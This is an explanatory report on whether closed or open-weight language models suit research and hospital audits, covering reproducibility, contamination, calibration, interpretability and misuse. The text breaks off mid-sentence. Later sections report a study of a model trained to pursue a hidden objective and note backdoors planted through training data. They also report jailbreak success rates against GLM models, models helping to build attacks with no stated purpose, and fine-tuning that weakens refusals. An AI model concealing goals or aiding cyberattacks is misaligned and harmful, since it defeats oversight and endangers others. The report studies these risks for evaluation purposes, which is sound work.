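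The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns the text it generates but little information about the alternatives. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test what a model has learned about the physical world by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the filling. Some APIs return probabilities for the few most likely words, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that returns the probability of a word the user picks.

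They then set out which research goals each kind of model can support.

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing candidate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model behaves | Only if the versioning problem is reduced | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are both dealt with | Yes |
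| Explaining behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if all three problems are dealt with | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, though it may also take the training data or code |

A closed model is enough for the two goals that don't require anyone to run it again. One success shows that a task is possible, even if the provider later retires the model, and a mathematician can check a proof without the model that wrote it. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in studies of how popular products affect people, since those are the products people use.

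The third row covers a department that wants to know how accurate a model is on the department's own reports. To reduce the versioning problem, a provider would have to let customers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give assurances that customers could rely on. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all this. They conclude that a higher reported score generally doesn't justify choosing a closed model.

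That is probably too strict for a hospital, which doesn't need a finding to hold for all time and can retest a closed model every month on its own reports. GPT-5-Thinking's 35-point lead over the best open-weight model in choosing scans is unlikely to disappear between two monthly tests. The argument is much stronger for a published comparison that other researchers will cite for years.

### How much hosted models change

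The best-known evidence of change comes from *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the figures first reported in the press, which the Genetic Literacy Project repeated, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime in March and 2.4% in June.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test results didn't show any loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, all four models were equally bad at the task, and only the default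 guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues also reported that GPT-4's accuracy on a mixture of primes and composites fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. They attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. If half the numbers were composite, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March result fits it less well, because 84% is far above that score. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months. Zou, a co-author, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

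The distinction between ability and behaviour matters little in practice to someone whose software depends on GPT-4, since a prompt that worked in March needed rewriting in June. But the study compared two dated versions, so it doesn't show that a version changes after a customer has requested it by date.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, quote OpenAI's promise that for a pinned model "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". They wanted to test this promise, but too few of the papers they examined had specified a model version.

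Chauvin and colleagues came closer to a test. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, an endpoint being one model as served by one provider. They asked for one fragment of text in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest fragments. These values wobble from one request to the next even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages from one 24-hour window with those from the next:

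S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ − a₂|

Here a₁ and a₂ are a fragment's average log probability in the two windows, and n is the number of different fragments seen. They recorded a suspected change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1 means a probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7.

In Chauvin and colleagues' laboratory trials on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, while the two older methods they compared it with would cost $146 and $332. They set a much less sensitive threshold for the live endpoints to filter out small shifts.

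| Provider | Models | Endpoints | Combined time watched | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 2.8 years | 1 | 0.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | Closed | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 | 1.3 |
| Seven other companies | Open-weight | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 | 1.1 |

If OpenAI's endpoints had changed as often as the open-weight ones, the researchers would have expected to see about seven changes. They saw none, which is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise, at least for large changes. The result doesn't extend to every company that sells OpenAI's models, because one of the changes on Azure was in GPT-4o. The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter.

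Providers can also make mistakes that don't show up in a version number. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted model. It recommends that customers test each update before relying on it, as they would a new version of any other software. A radiology department could do this with a few hundred old reports for which it knows the correct answers.

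### What happens when a provider retires a model

Researchers cannot use even an unchanging snapshot of a model after the provider switches it off. OpenAI released Codex, a model for writing computer code, in August 2021 and announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue it. Nearly a hundred papers had used Codex by then, according to Blankvoort (2026) in *The benefits of open-source AI*, and nobody outside OpenAI could repeat their experiments on the original model.

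OpenAI currently gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, which gives a researcher time to finish an experiment but doesn't help someone who wants to repeat it two years later. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore make an old model available again, but this helps outside researchers only if Anthropic lets them run it.

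### Attempts to repeat published experiments

Angermeir and colleagues examined how often published results can be reproduced. They collected 85 papers with language-model experiments from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The researchers repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. They partly reproduced the results of two studies and could not reproduce those of the other three.

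The table gives some of the published values and the range that contained the middle 95% of the repeated results.

| Task | Measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from Python | Successful translations | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Translating programs from Go | Successful translations | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Summarising PHP code | Quality score | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 |
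| Finding security flaws | Precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
| Finding security flaws | Accuracy | 51.8% | 50.3–53.8% |
| Sorting log messages from one system | Grouping score | 0.968 | 0.971–0.990 |

The translation results differ most from the original, but the cause is unclear. The original paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose one. They also had to assemble the software that ran the translated programs. Either could explain a gap of about 30 points. The precision figure for security flaws counts as reproduced, but that means little because almost any value between 53% and 81% would have counted.

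Retired models affected five of the 18 papers according to the study's table, or "at least four" according to its text. Missing files affected six papers, unspecified software versions another six, and ordinary programming errors five. Some papers had several of these problems. Only the retirements are specific to closed models. Angermeir and colleagues chose only papers that used OpenAI's models, so they can't say whether experiments on open-weight models would have been easier to reproduce.

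In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, and any code and data the papers linked to, and sorted the faults they found into seven categories. They did not try to rerun the experiments.

| Category | Typical fault | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | Missing licence, restricted data or model | 230 | 35.9% |
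| Code and execution | No code, or code that won't run | 227 | 35.5% |
| Versioning | No exact version of a model, dataset or program | 206 | 32.2% |
| Environment and tools | Missing list of required software or hardware | 135 | 21.1% |
| Model | Missing weights, prompts or settings | 59 | 9.2% |
| Data | Unavailable or poorly described data | 51 | 8.0% |
| Documentation | Missing or unclear instructions | 23 | 3.6% |
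| No fault found | | 85 | 13.3% |

Some of these counts look too low by the study's own definitions. A missing prompt is supposed to count as a model fault, but Siddiq and colleagues list only 59 papers with model faults, even though they report that 199 didn't give their exact prompts. Likewise, they list 135 papers with an environment fault, although 572 didn't mention their hardware. They may have recorded only the omissions they thought serious. The table is better for seeing which faults are common than for estimating how many papers are repeatable.

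The share of papers with versioning faults rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise partly to closed APIs. Their data can't confirm this because they don't separate papers that used closed models from those that used open-weight ones. The sample also changed. The papers from before 2024 come from many journals, conferences and preprints, while most of the later ones come from three top conferences.

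Conferences award badges to papers whose supporting material passes a check, but a badge is weak evidence that the material is sound. Of the 34 badged papers from 2025, 17 had a versioning fault. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the 16 papers with a badge for reusable material no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

### Why the same weights can give different output

Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so they can still run it after its developer retires it. But the same prompt often produces different outputs, even when the user sets the randomness to zero so that the model always picks the likeliest next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding.

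Computers store most numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

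Thinking Machines Lab shows that running the same large multiplication a thousand times on the same graphics processor gives results identical to the last digit. The main cause of differences between repeated runs is therefore not that the processor does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, though this is a common explanation.

The order in which a server adds numbers for one user's request depends on how many other requests arrive at about the same time, because the server processes them together as a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can calculate a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the parts at the end.

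Most of the resulting differences are tiny. But if two possible next words have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which is more likely. The model then writes a different word, and everything after it can differ too.

According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from the open-weight Qwen3-235B in 2025, with the randomness set to zero, and got 80 different texts. It then replaced the parts of the software that add up numbers with versions that add them in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running open-weight models, adopted the same method.

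The fixed order can be slower, since it sometimes leaves part of the processor idle. It also doesn't guarantee the same results on a different processor or software version, which may round differently. A department that runs a model on its own machine can accept the loss of speed, or process one report at a time so that the batch size never varies. A customer of a closed model has neither option unless the provider offers it.

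Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues ran each model only once on their altered radiology reports, so the one-point difference they found on contradictions in CT reports could plausibly change on a second run. The 12-point overall gap is much less likely to change.

### Whether hosts serve the model they name

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models on third-party hosts. One of DeepSeek's V3 models changed three times on Fireworks between June and December 2025. These findings are evidence against Michaelov and colleagues' suggestion that renting an open-weight model from such a host is a cheap way to solve the versioning problem.

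The researchers asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks didn't reply. A change may be harmless, such as an update to the software that runs the model. In one case on the host Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed. But a host can also save money by storing the weights with fewer digits, which may make the model less accurate. The method can't distinguish between these causes.

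*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compared endpoints offering a model under the same name. Its monitoring program repeatedly samples their outputs and tests whether the distribution has shifted. The paper found large differences in stability, both between hosts and within a single host.

Neither result proves that a host substituted another model. An endpoint could change its software every month while still serving the right weights, or consistently serve the wrong weights. To check which model a host is serving, someone has to run the published weights and compare the output with the host's. A department could rent a large machine for a day, record the model's answers to a few hundred prompts, and use them to check any host it considers. It couldn't do this with a closed model because it would have no independent copy to run.

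### What to record for a repeatable run

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) gives an unusually full record of an experiment on hosted open-weight models. A language model supervised a simulated distillation column, a tall vessel that separates two liquids by boiling. Every five minutes, the model set purity targets for the top and bottom of the column, and a conventional controller adjusted the flows to meet them. In some runs, a safety check first simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked any targets that would break a limit.

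Rosenthal lists six things that another researcher would need to know.

| Item | In the main experiment |
|---|---|
| Weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which anyone can download |
| Chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads | Published with the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 |
| Seeds, the starting numbers for random choices | Ten per test condition, fixed in the published code |
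| Protocol for sending requests | OpenAI's Chat Completions format |
| Host | Novita, through OpenRouter, with automatic switching to other hosts turned off |

Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word, and a top-p of 0.95 restricts it to the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. Rosenthal argues that closed APIs weaken at least three of the six items, because providers retire versions, update models without notice and hide their templates.

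The experiment shows that six items aren't enough, because a complete record also has to include what the host did, not only what the researcher asked for. Rosenthal asked for the model's step-by-step reasoning to be turned off, but Novita's template ignored the setting, so the model reasoned before every answer. Anyone who downloaded the weights and followed the request as written would have run a different experiment.

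The exact prompt matters too. Under one set of conditions, in six of ten runs, the model treated a disturbed column as the new target and let the purity drift. After Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, the failure did not occur in any of the ten runs. The record should also give the numerical precision. Rosenthal used Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super at 4 bits per weight on one host and 16 on another, and expects the two to behave consistently but not identically.

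### Identical output, statistical agreement and the same conclusion

Even with fixed seeds, Rosenthal's runs at temperature 1.0 didn't repeat exactly, except when the prompt was clarified. With the clarified prompt, also at temperature 1.0, all ten runs under each set of conditions followed numerically identical paths. Repeatability therefore depends partly on whether the task leaves the model a choice. A department that needs to show exactly what a model wrote about a patient should save the output, because rerunning the model may not recreate it.

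Most research needs only statistical agreement, meaning that a new set of runs gives about the same average and spread. Rosenthal repeated one test of the safety check with ten new runs. The median error was about 0.50 in the first set and 0.486 in the second, compared with 6.40 without the check. However, in the first set, seven of the 48 blocks under two sets of conditions had stopped the model from returning to the correct target, while in the second set none of 47 did. Someone who saw only the first set might have reported this as a regular flaw in the safety check.

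Two experiments can also produce different numbers and support the same conclusion. The language model's error in correcting disturbances was about ten times that of a conventional controller working alone with DeepSeek, and about 1.7 times with Nemotron. The two models also ran at different temperatures and with different reasoning settings, so the difference between the two ratios has several possible causes. Both results support leaving disturbance correction to the conventional controller.

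One of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues repeated had found that adding information to the prompt improved summaries of computer code. When they repeated it on what may have been a newer version of GPT-3.5, the method still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries worse than the baseline for Python and PHP.

DeepSeek had beaten the conventional controller at bringing the column to its target from an unfavourable start, and Nemotron's finished runs gave a similar ratio. But only 33 of Nemotron's 800 runs on that task finished, and those may have been the easiest, so Rosenthal doesn't count them as confirmation.

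## Audits of documents, training data and weights

Someone who can reproduce a model's answer may still be unable to explain it. If a model leaves a lung nodule out of a report, an auditor may want four things, of which downloaded weights provide only one.

| What the auditor wants | A question it could help settle | Do open weights supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about how the developer made the model | Did anyone test it on medical text before release? | No |
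| The training data | Did it contain the questions used to test the model? | No, only fully open models come with it |
| The internal computation | Did the model register the nodule and then drop it? | Yes, as numbers that are hard to interpret |
| A record of the case | What text went in, and what came out? | No, the hospital has to save it |

A hospital can save records from an open-weight or closed model, but some closed models' APIs don't return the raw reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* gives GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a closed model whose API returned everything the model generated. A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself can save both the reasoning and the answer.

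### What developers disclose

Mozilla's 2026 comparison of sixteen open releases used marks of yes, partial and no, with the Open Source Initiative's ten-point definition of open source as its reference. Nine of the ten points concern the licence, such as whether it forbids certain uses, and the other concerns source code. A release could do well on all ten even if its developer gave auditors no information about the training data. Mozilla's finding that none of the sixteen came with the full data recipe is therefore more relevant to audits than the licence marks.

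The European Open Source AI Index, run from Radboud University in the Netherlands, looks at data more closely. According to the guidelines in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, reviewers mark each model open, partial or closed on 14 criteria:

- **Availability:** training data and weights for both the base model and the finished model, and the training code.
- **Documentation:** the code, the hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet describing the data.
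- **Access:** a software package, an API and the licence.

The August 2026 version shows 12 of these, leaving out the package and the API. It lists more than 120 models, apparently from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, comes first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, then BLOOMZ and OLMo. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is in the lower half, and Alibaba's Qwen is near the bottom. Lumo is last. The company Proton calls this assistant open source, but the index's reviewers found nothing open about it.

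Artificial Analysis also scores models for openness. Its *Openness Index Methodology* grades access and licensing for the weights and the training data on scales from 0 to 3. When the index launched in December 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave OLMo the top score, 89, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 a score of 67.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded the transparency of 13 companies, including those with closed models. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. The companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 the year before, though the indicators and the list of companies had both changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The table shows the share of indicators that each of seven companies met on six topics.

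| Topic | IBM (open-weight) | DeepSeek (open-weight) | Meta (open-weight) | Alibaba (open-weight) | Anthropic (closed) | OpenAI (closed) | Google (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | 100% | 17% | 33% | 17% | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| Size, content and availability of the data | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic facts about the model | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
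| Risks | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Measures against those risks | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 100% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 57% | 71% | 43% |

Open-weight developers scored higher on average, mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models far more people use, averaged 30. Those three disclosed more than Anthropic and OpenAI about how their models are built, but much less about risks. For example, the documents for Claude contained more about safety testing than those for Qwen.

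Part of the difference may reflect how much effort companies put into answering. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and Wan and colleagues compiled the other six, including those for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic. Scores also depend on the criteria. IBM's Granite has the best score in this index but is only in the middle of the European list, which gives credit for things like peer-reviewed papers. The European list also covers a later version of the model.

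All these audits mainly check what developers have published, which can be wrong. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Outsiders can check this overlap themselves when a model's training data are public.

### Searching the training data

OLMo is a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to the weights, the code and the data for each stage of training.

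The simplest search looks for exact matches. A program takes each run of, say, 13 consecutive words or word fragments in a test question and checks whether it also occurs in the training data. *Dolma* (2024) describes such an audit of the data for the first OLMo models. The audit found more than 90% of the questions in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, in that data. The developers removed contaminated documents before training their smallest model.

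A reworded question escapes this kind of search. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for questions with the same substance in different words. They used a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

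similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Researchers used embeddings to compare each test question with all of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They then used another language model to check whether the closest matches posed the same problem. Computing the embeddings took eight large processors about two days.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word into OLMo's reinforcement-learning data. OLMo's developers had reported results on that test and have since corrected the mistake. For CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, 76% of the questions had at least one equivalent in the data. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the equivalents that the researchers found.

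To see whether such overlap raises scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and tested them on the other half. They mixed in about four reworded questions per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, while scores on related tests mostly did not rise. However, the effect varied between benchmarks, and they had found no MuSR questions in OLMo's own data, so the experiment doesn't show how much overlap inflated OLMo's published scores.

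It does show that a model can gain ten points without improving at the wider skill a test is meant to measure, which is another reason to distrust high scores on public medical examinations.

Mistral released weights without data. In an article about the release for the European index, Liesenfeld (2025) concludes that "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible" without documented data. This claim is too strong for a radiology department, which can test any model on its own unpublished reports.

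Published data also allow a search in the other direction, from an answer to its possible sources. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages in a model's output that also occur word for word in its training data. It uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Each step of a search halves the remaining list, so finding a phrase among 4 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

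Rewording is a problem here too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, so the tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15. Even an exact match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same phrase from thousands of other documents.

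### Replaying a training run

OLMo's users have to trust that the published data are the data its developers used. They could repeat the training, but rounding differences between machines would change the weights slightly, and they couldn't tell those changes from the effect of a few undeclared documents.

To solve this problem, the company Gensyn trained a small model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fixed the order of every addition and the order in which the model read its data, so that Nvidia processors, Apple processors and ordinary computer chips all produce exactly the same numbers. The team published the data, the training code, a copy of the model from every 100th step, and a hash for each step. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one digit of the file almost certainly changes the hash.

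To check a step, an auditor loads the nearest earlier copy of the model and reconstructs the training text that came next. The audit software repeats on one machine the calculations that Gensyn had divided among 48 processors, and updates the weights. If the hash of the result matches the published one, the training followed the declared recipe at that step. Training took about 85,000 steps of about 4.7 million tokens each, or roughly 400 billion tokens in total. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many auditors.

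Training OPEN-1B took about five times longer than it would have with standard software on the same machines. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model and does worse on benchmarks. It has 1.6 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models, and nobody has shown that a company could afford to train a model of their size this way. The audit also relies on a library of calculations that Gensyn describes as proprietary.

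An audit can verify a training run without removing bias from the model, according to Donaghy and colleagues. They also cite research showing that a few training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain phrase triggers. The audit can prove that nobody secretly added such examples, but if they were in the declared data from the start, someone would still have to find them among 400 billion tokens.

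### Checking a model's confidence

An auditor can compare a model's confidence with its results without knowing anything about how the model was made. If a question has a fixed set of answers, the software can record the probability the model gave to the answer it chose. A model is well calibrated if its answers at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

If a model gives 100 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 70 are right, its calibration gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Doctors who trusted that confidence level would expect 10 wrong diagnoses and get 30. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference because, if each diagnosis independently had a 90% chance of being right, the standard deviation of the number right would be √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, and 70 is more than six standard deviations below the expected 90.

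Auditors often summarise a whole test by sorting the answers into groups by confidence and taking a weighted average of the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. If the model gave another 100 diagnoses at 60% confidence and got 60 right, its overall error would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. This average is lower than the gap of 0.20, but the entire error is in the confident answers, which a busy doctor is least likely to check.

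The department can use its own past cases to correct the model's confidence figures. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's log odds by a constant. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, 90% confidence has log odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the observed 70% accuracy has log odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Dividing 2.20 by 0.85 gives a constant of about 2.6. The same constant would lower a reported 99% to about 85%. In practice, the department would estimate the constant from answers at many levels of confidence. The correction brings the reported confidence closer to the observed accuracy, but it can't show which 30 of the 100 diagnoses are wrong.

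Probabilities are harder to use when answers are free text. A model might divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are the same diagnosis. If the model reasons before answering, it may choose a diagnosis during the reasoning, and the probability of the final words will then be close to 100% even if the reasoning was doubtful.

Open weights give access to all of these probabilities, but only some closed services return any. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints that all returned them. These included closed models from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft Azure, but none from Anthropic or Google. Support can differ between models from the same company, so a department should check the exact version it plans to use. If that version returns no probabilities, the department can ask it the same question 20 times and count how often the answers agree. This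 works with any API but costs 20 times as much, and the agreement rate needs the same check against real results.

### What the weights can reveal

A well-calibrated model can still be right for the wrong reasons. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find those reasons by studying the calculations inside a model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

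One of the older tools is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a concept from a model's internal values. A hospital could train one to test whether a patient's ethnicity can be read from those values while the model makes a diagnosis. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not have used it. To find out, a researcher has to change those values and see whether the diagnosis changes, which requires the weights.

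Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. The autoencoders break a model's internal values down into thousands of features, each active on only a small share of texts, and researchers try to work out what each feature represents. Barez and colleagues list several ways this can fail, including that repeating the procedure with a different random start can produce different features. They also warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. This seems a serious danger in a courtroom, where a picture of a "nodule feature" might persuade people more than it should.

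Some evidence suggests that such access helps auditors find hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model text, failed. Because the successful teams had both, the experiment can't show how much the weights contributed. The teams also knew there was something to find.

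Political slant is easier to test for, since an auditor can ask a model about disputed subjects and compare its answers with those of other models. Donaghy and colleagues cite several such studies from 2025 and 2026 of open-weight models. They add that some biases are hard or impossible to detect until someone tests the particular subject. An auditor can run these tests through an API, but with the weights can also tell whether the slant comes from the model or from a filter the host added.

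Some companies refuse to use Chinese models even on their own machines, because they worry that the output might be compromised. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, current techniques can't rule this out without the training data, though the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the models are probably safe. Even with the data, an audit might miss a backdoor, because planting one takes so few documents. A hospital could reduce the risk more easily by limiting what the model can do, for instance by having it draft reports that a radiologist must approve.

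Anthropic has full access to its own models and still can't explain them completely. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. His team is turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A hospital with a smaller staff is unlikely to be able to explain an open-weight model more fully just because it can download the weights.

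### What closed providers offer instead

If few customers can interpret a model's weights, a closed provider can argue that documents and expert testing are more useful to customers than the weights. The provider can publish a system card, a long report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and give outside evaluators access that ordinary customers don't get. A large customer can also negotiate audit rights in its contract.

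The disclosures that Wan and colleagues examined give this argument some support. Only four of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Anthropic and OpenAI were also among the five that named the outside evaluators they hired to assess risks, whereas Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. But only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat, and only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they granted special access and roughly how many people had it. Wan and colleagues also point to unresolved questions about how independent the hired evaluators are.

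A radiology department needs to know how often a model misses a nodule in the department's own reports, but a system card describes general risks. Mozilla notes that closed services come by default with SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a company's security controls), HIPAA compliance (HIPAA is the US law on the privacy of health records) and zero data retention. None of these shows how often the model misses a nodule. With zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the text that customers send. This protects patients, but the hospital's own log may then be the only record of what the model wrote.

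The department can do most of its auditing without the weights. It can test a closed model on old reports, measure its calibration and save every input and output. It could ask in the contract for notice of changes, the provider's logs where they exist, and cooperation after an accident. These rights would probably be more useful to it than the weights.

A patient's lawsuit may begin years after the event, and the patient's lawyers will want their own expert to examine the model. A judge can order a provider to hand over evidence, but only if the provider still has it. After OpenAI retires a model snapshot, for example, an outside expert can run it only with OpenAI's help.

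A hospital that used an open-weight model could give both sides of a lawsuit the same copy of the weights, with a hash recorded on the day of the report to prove that nobody had changed them. Each expert could then rerun the case, changing one detail at a time. If the nodule appeared in the report whenever the expert deleted a line about an old scar, the court would have good evidence of what had gone wrong, even without an explanation of how the model works internally.

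## Misuse tests

A hospital that stores a copy of an open-weight model can still provide it to a court years later. The same permanence is a problem if the model can help someone commit a crime, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

### What a developer gives up

The table compares the safeguards on a closed model with those on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own machine. Most of it is based on *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

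| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them after a failure | The user can weaken them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The provider can see how people use the model | Nobody else can see |
| Banning of users | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
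| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Removal of dangerous material from the training data | The developer can do this before training | The gap in the model's knowledge remains unless someone fills it |

Further training can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally. The developer of a closed model can respond to such problems and even withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to do with two models under a US export order in June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it.

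A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter requests and ban customers. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Critics told them that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download the model.

Unmodified models also differ in how well they resist misuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack without any stated malicious purpose. A model that judges requests mainly by their wording is less likely to stop criminals who hide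 their purpose.

Anthropic reported a wider difference for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The general result is believable because AISI, which has no model to sell, also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested.

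### Marginal risk

A test can show that a model gives dangerous help without showing that its release makes the world more dangerous. If a library book already explains how to pick a lock, a model that gives the same explanation adds little. Marginal risk is what an open model adds to what people can already do:

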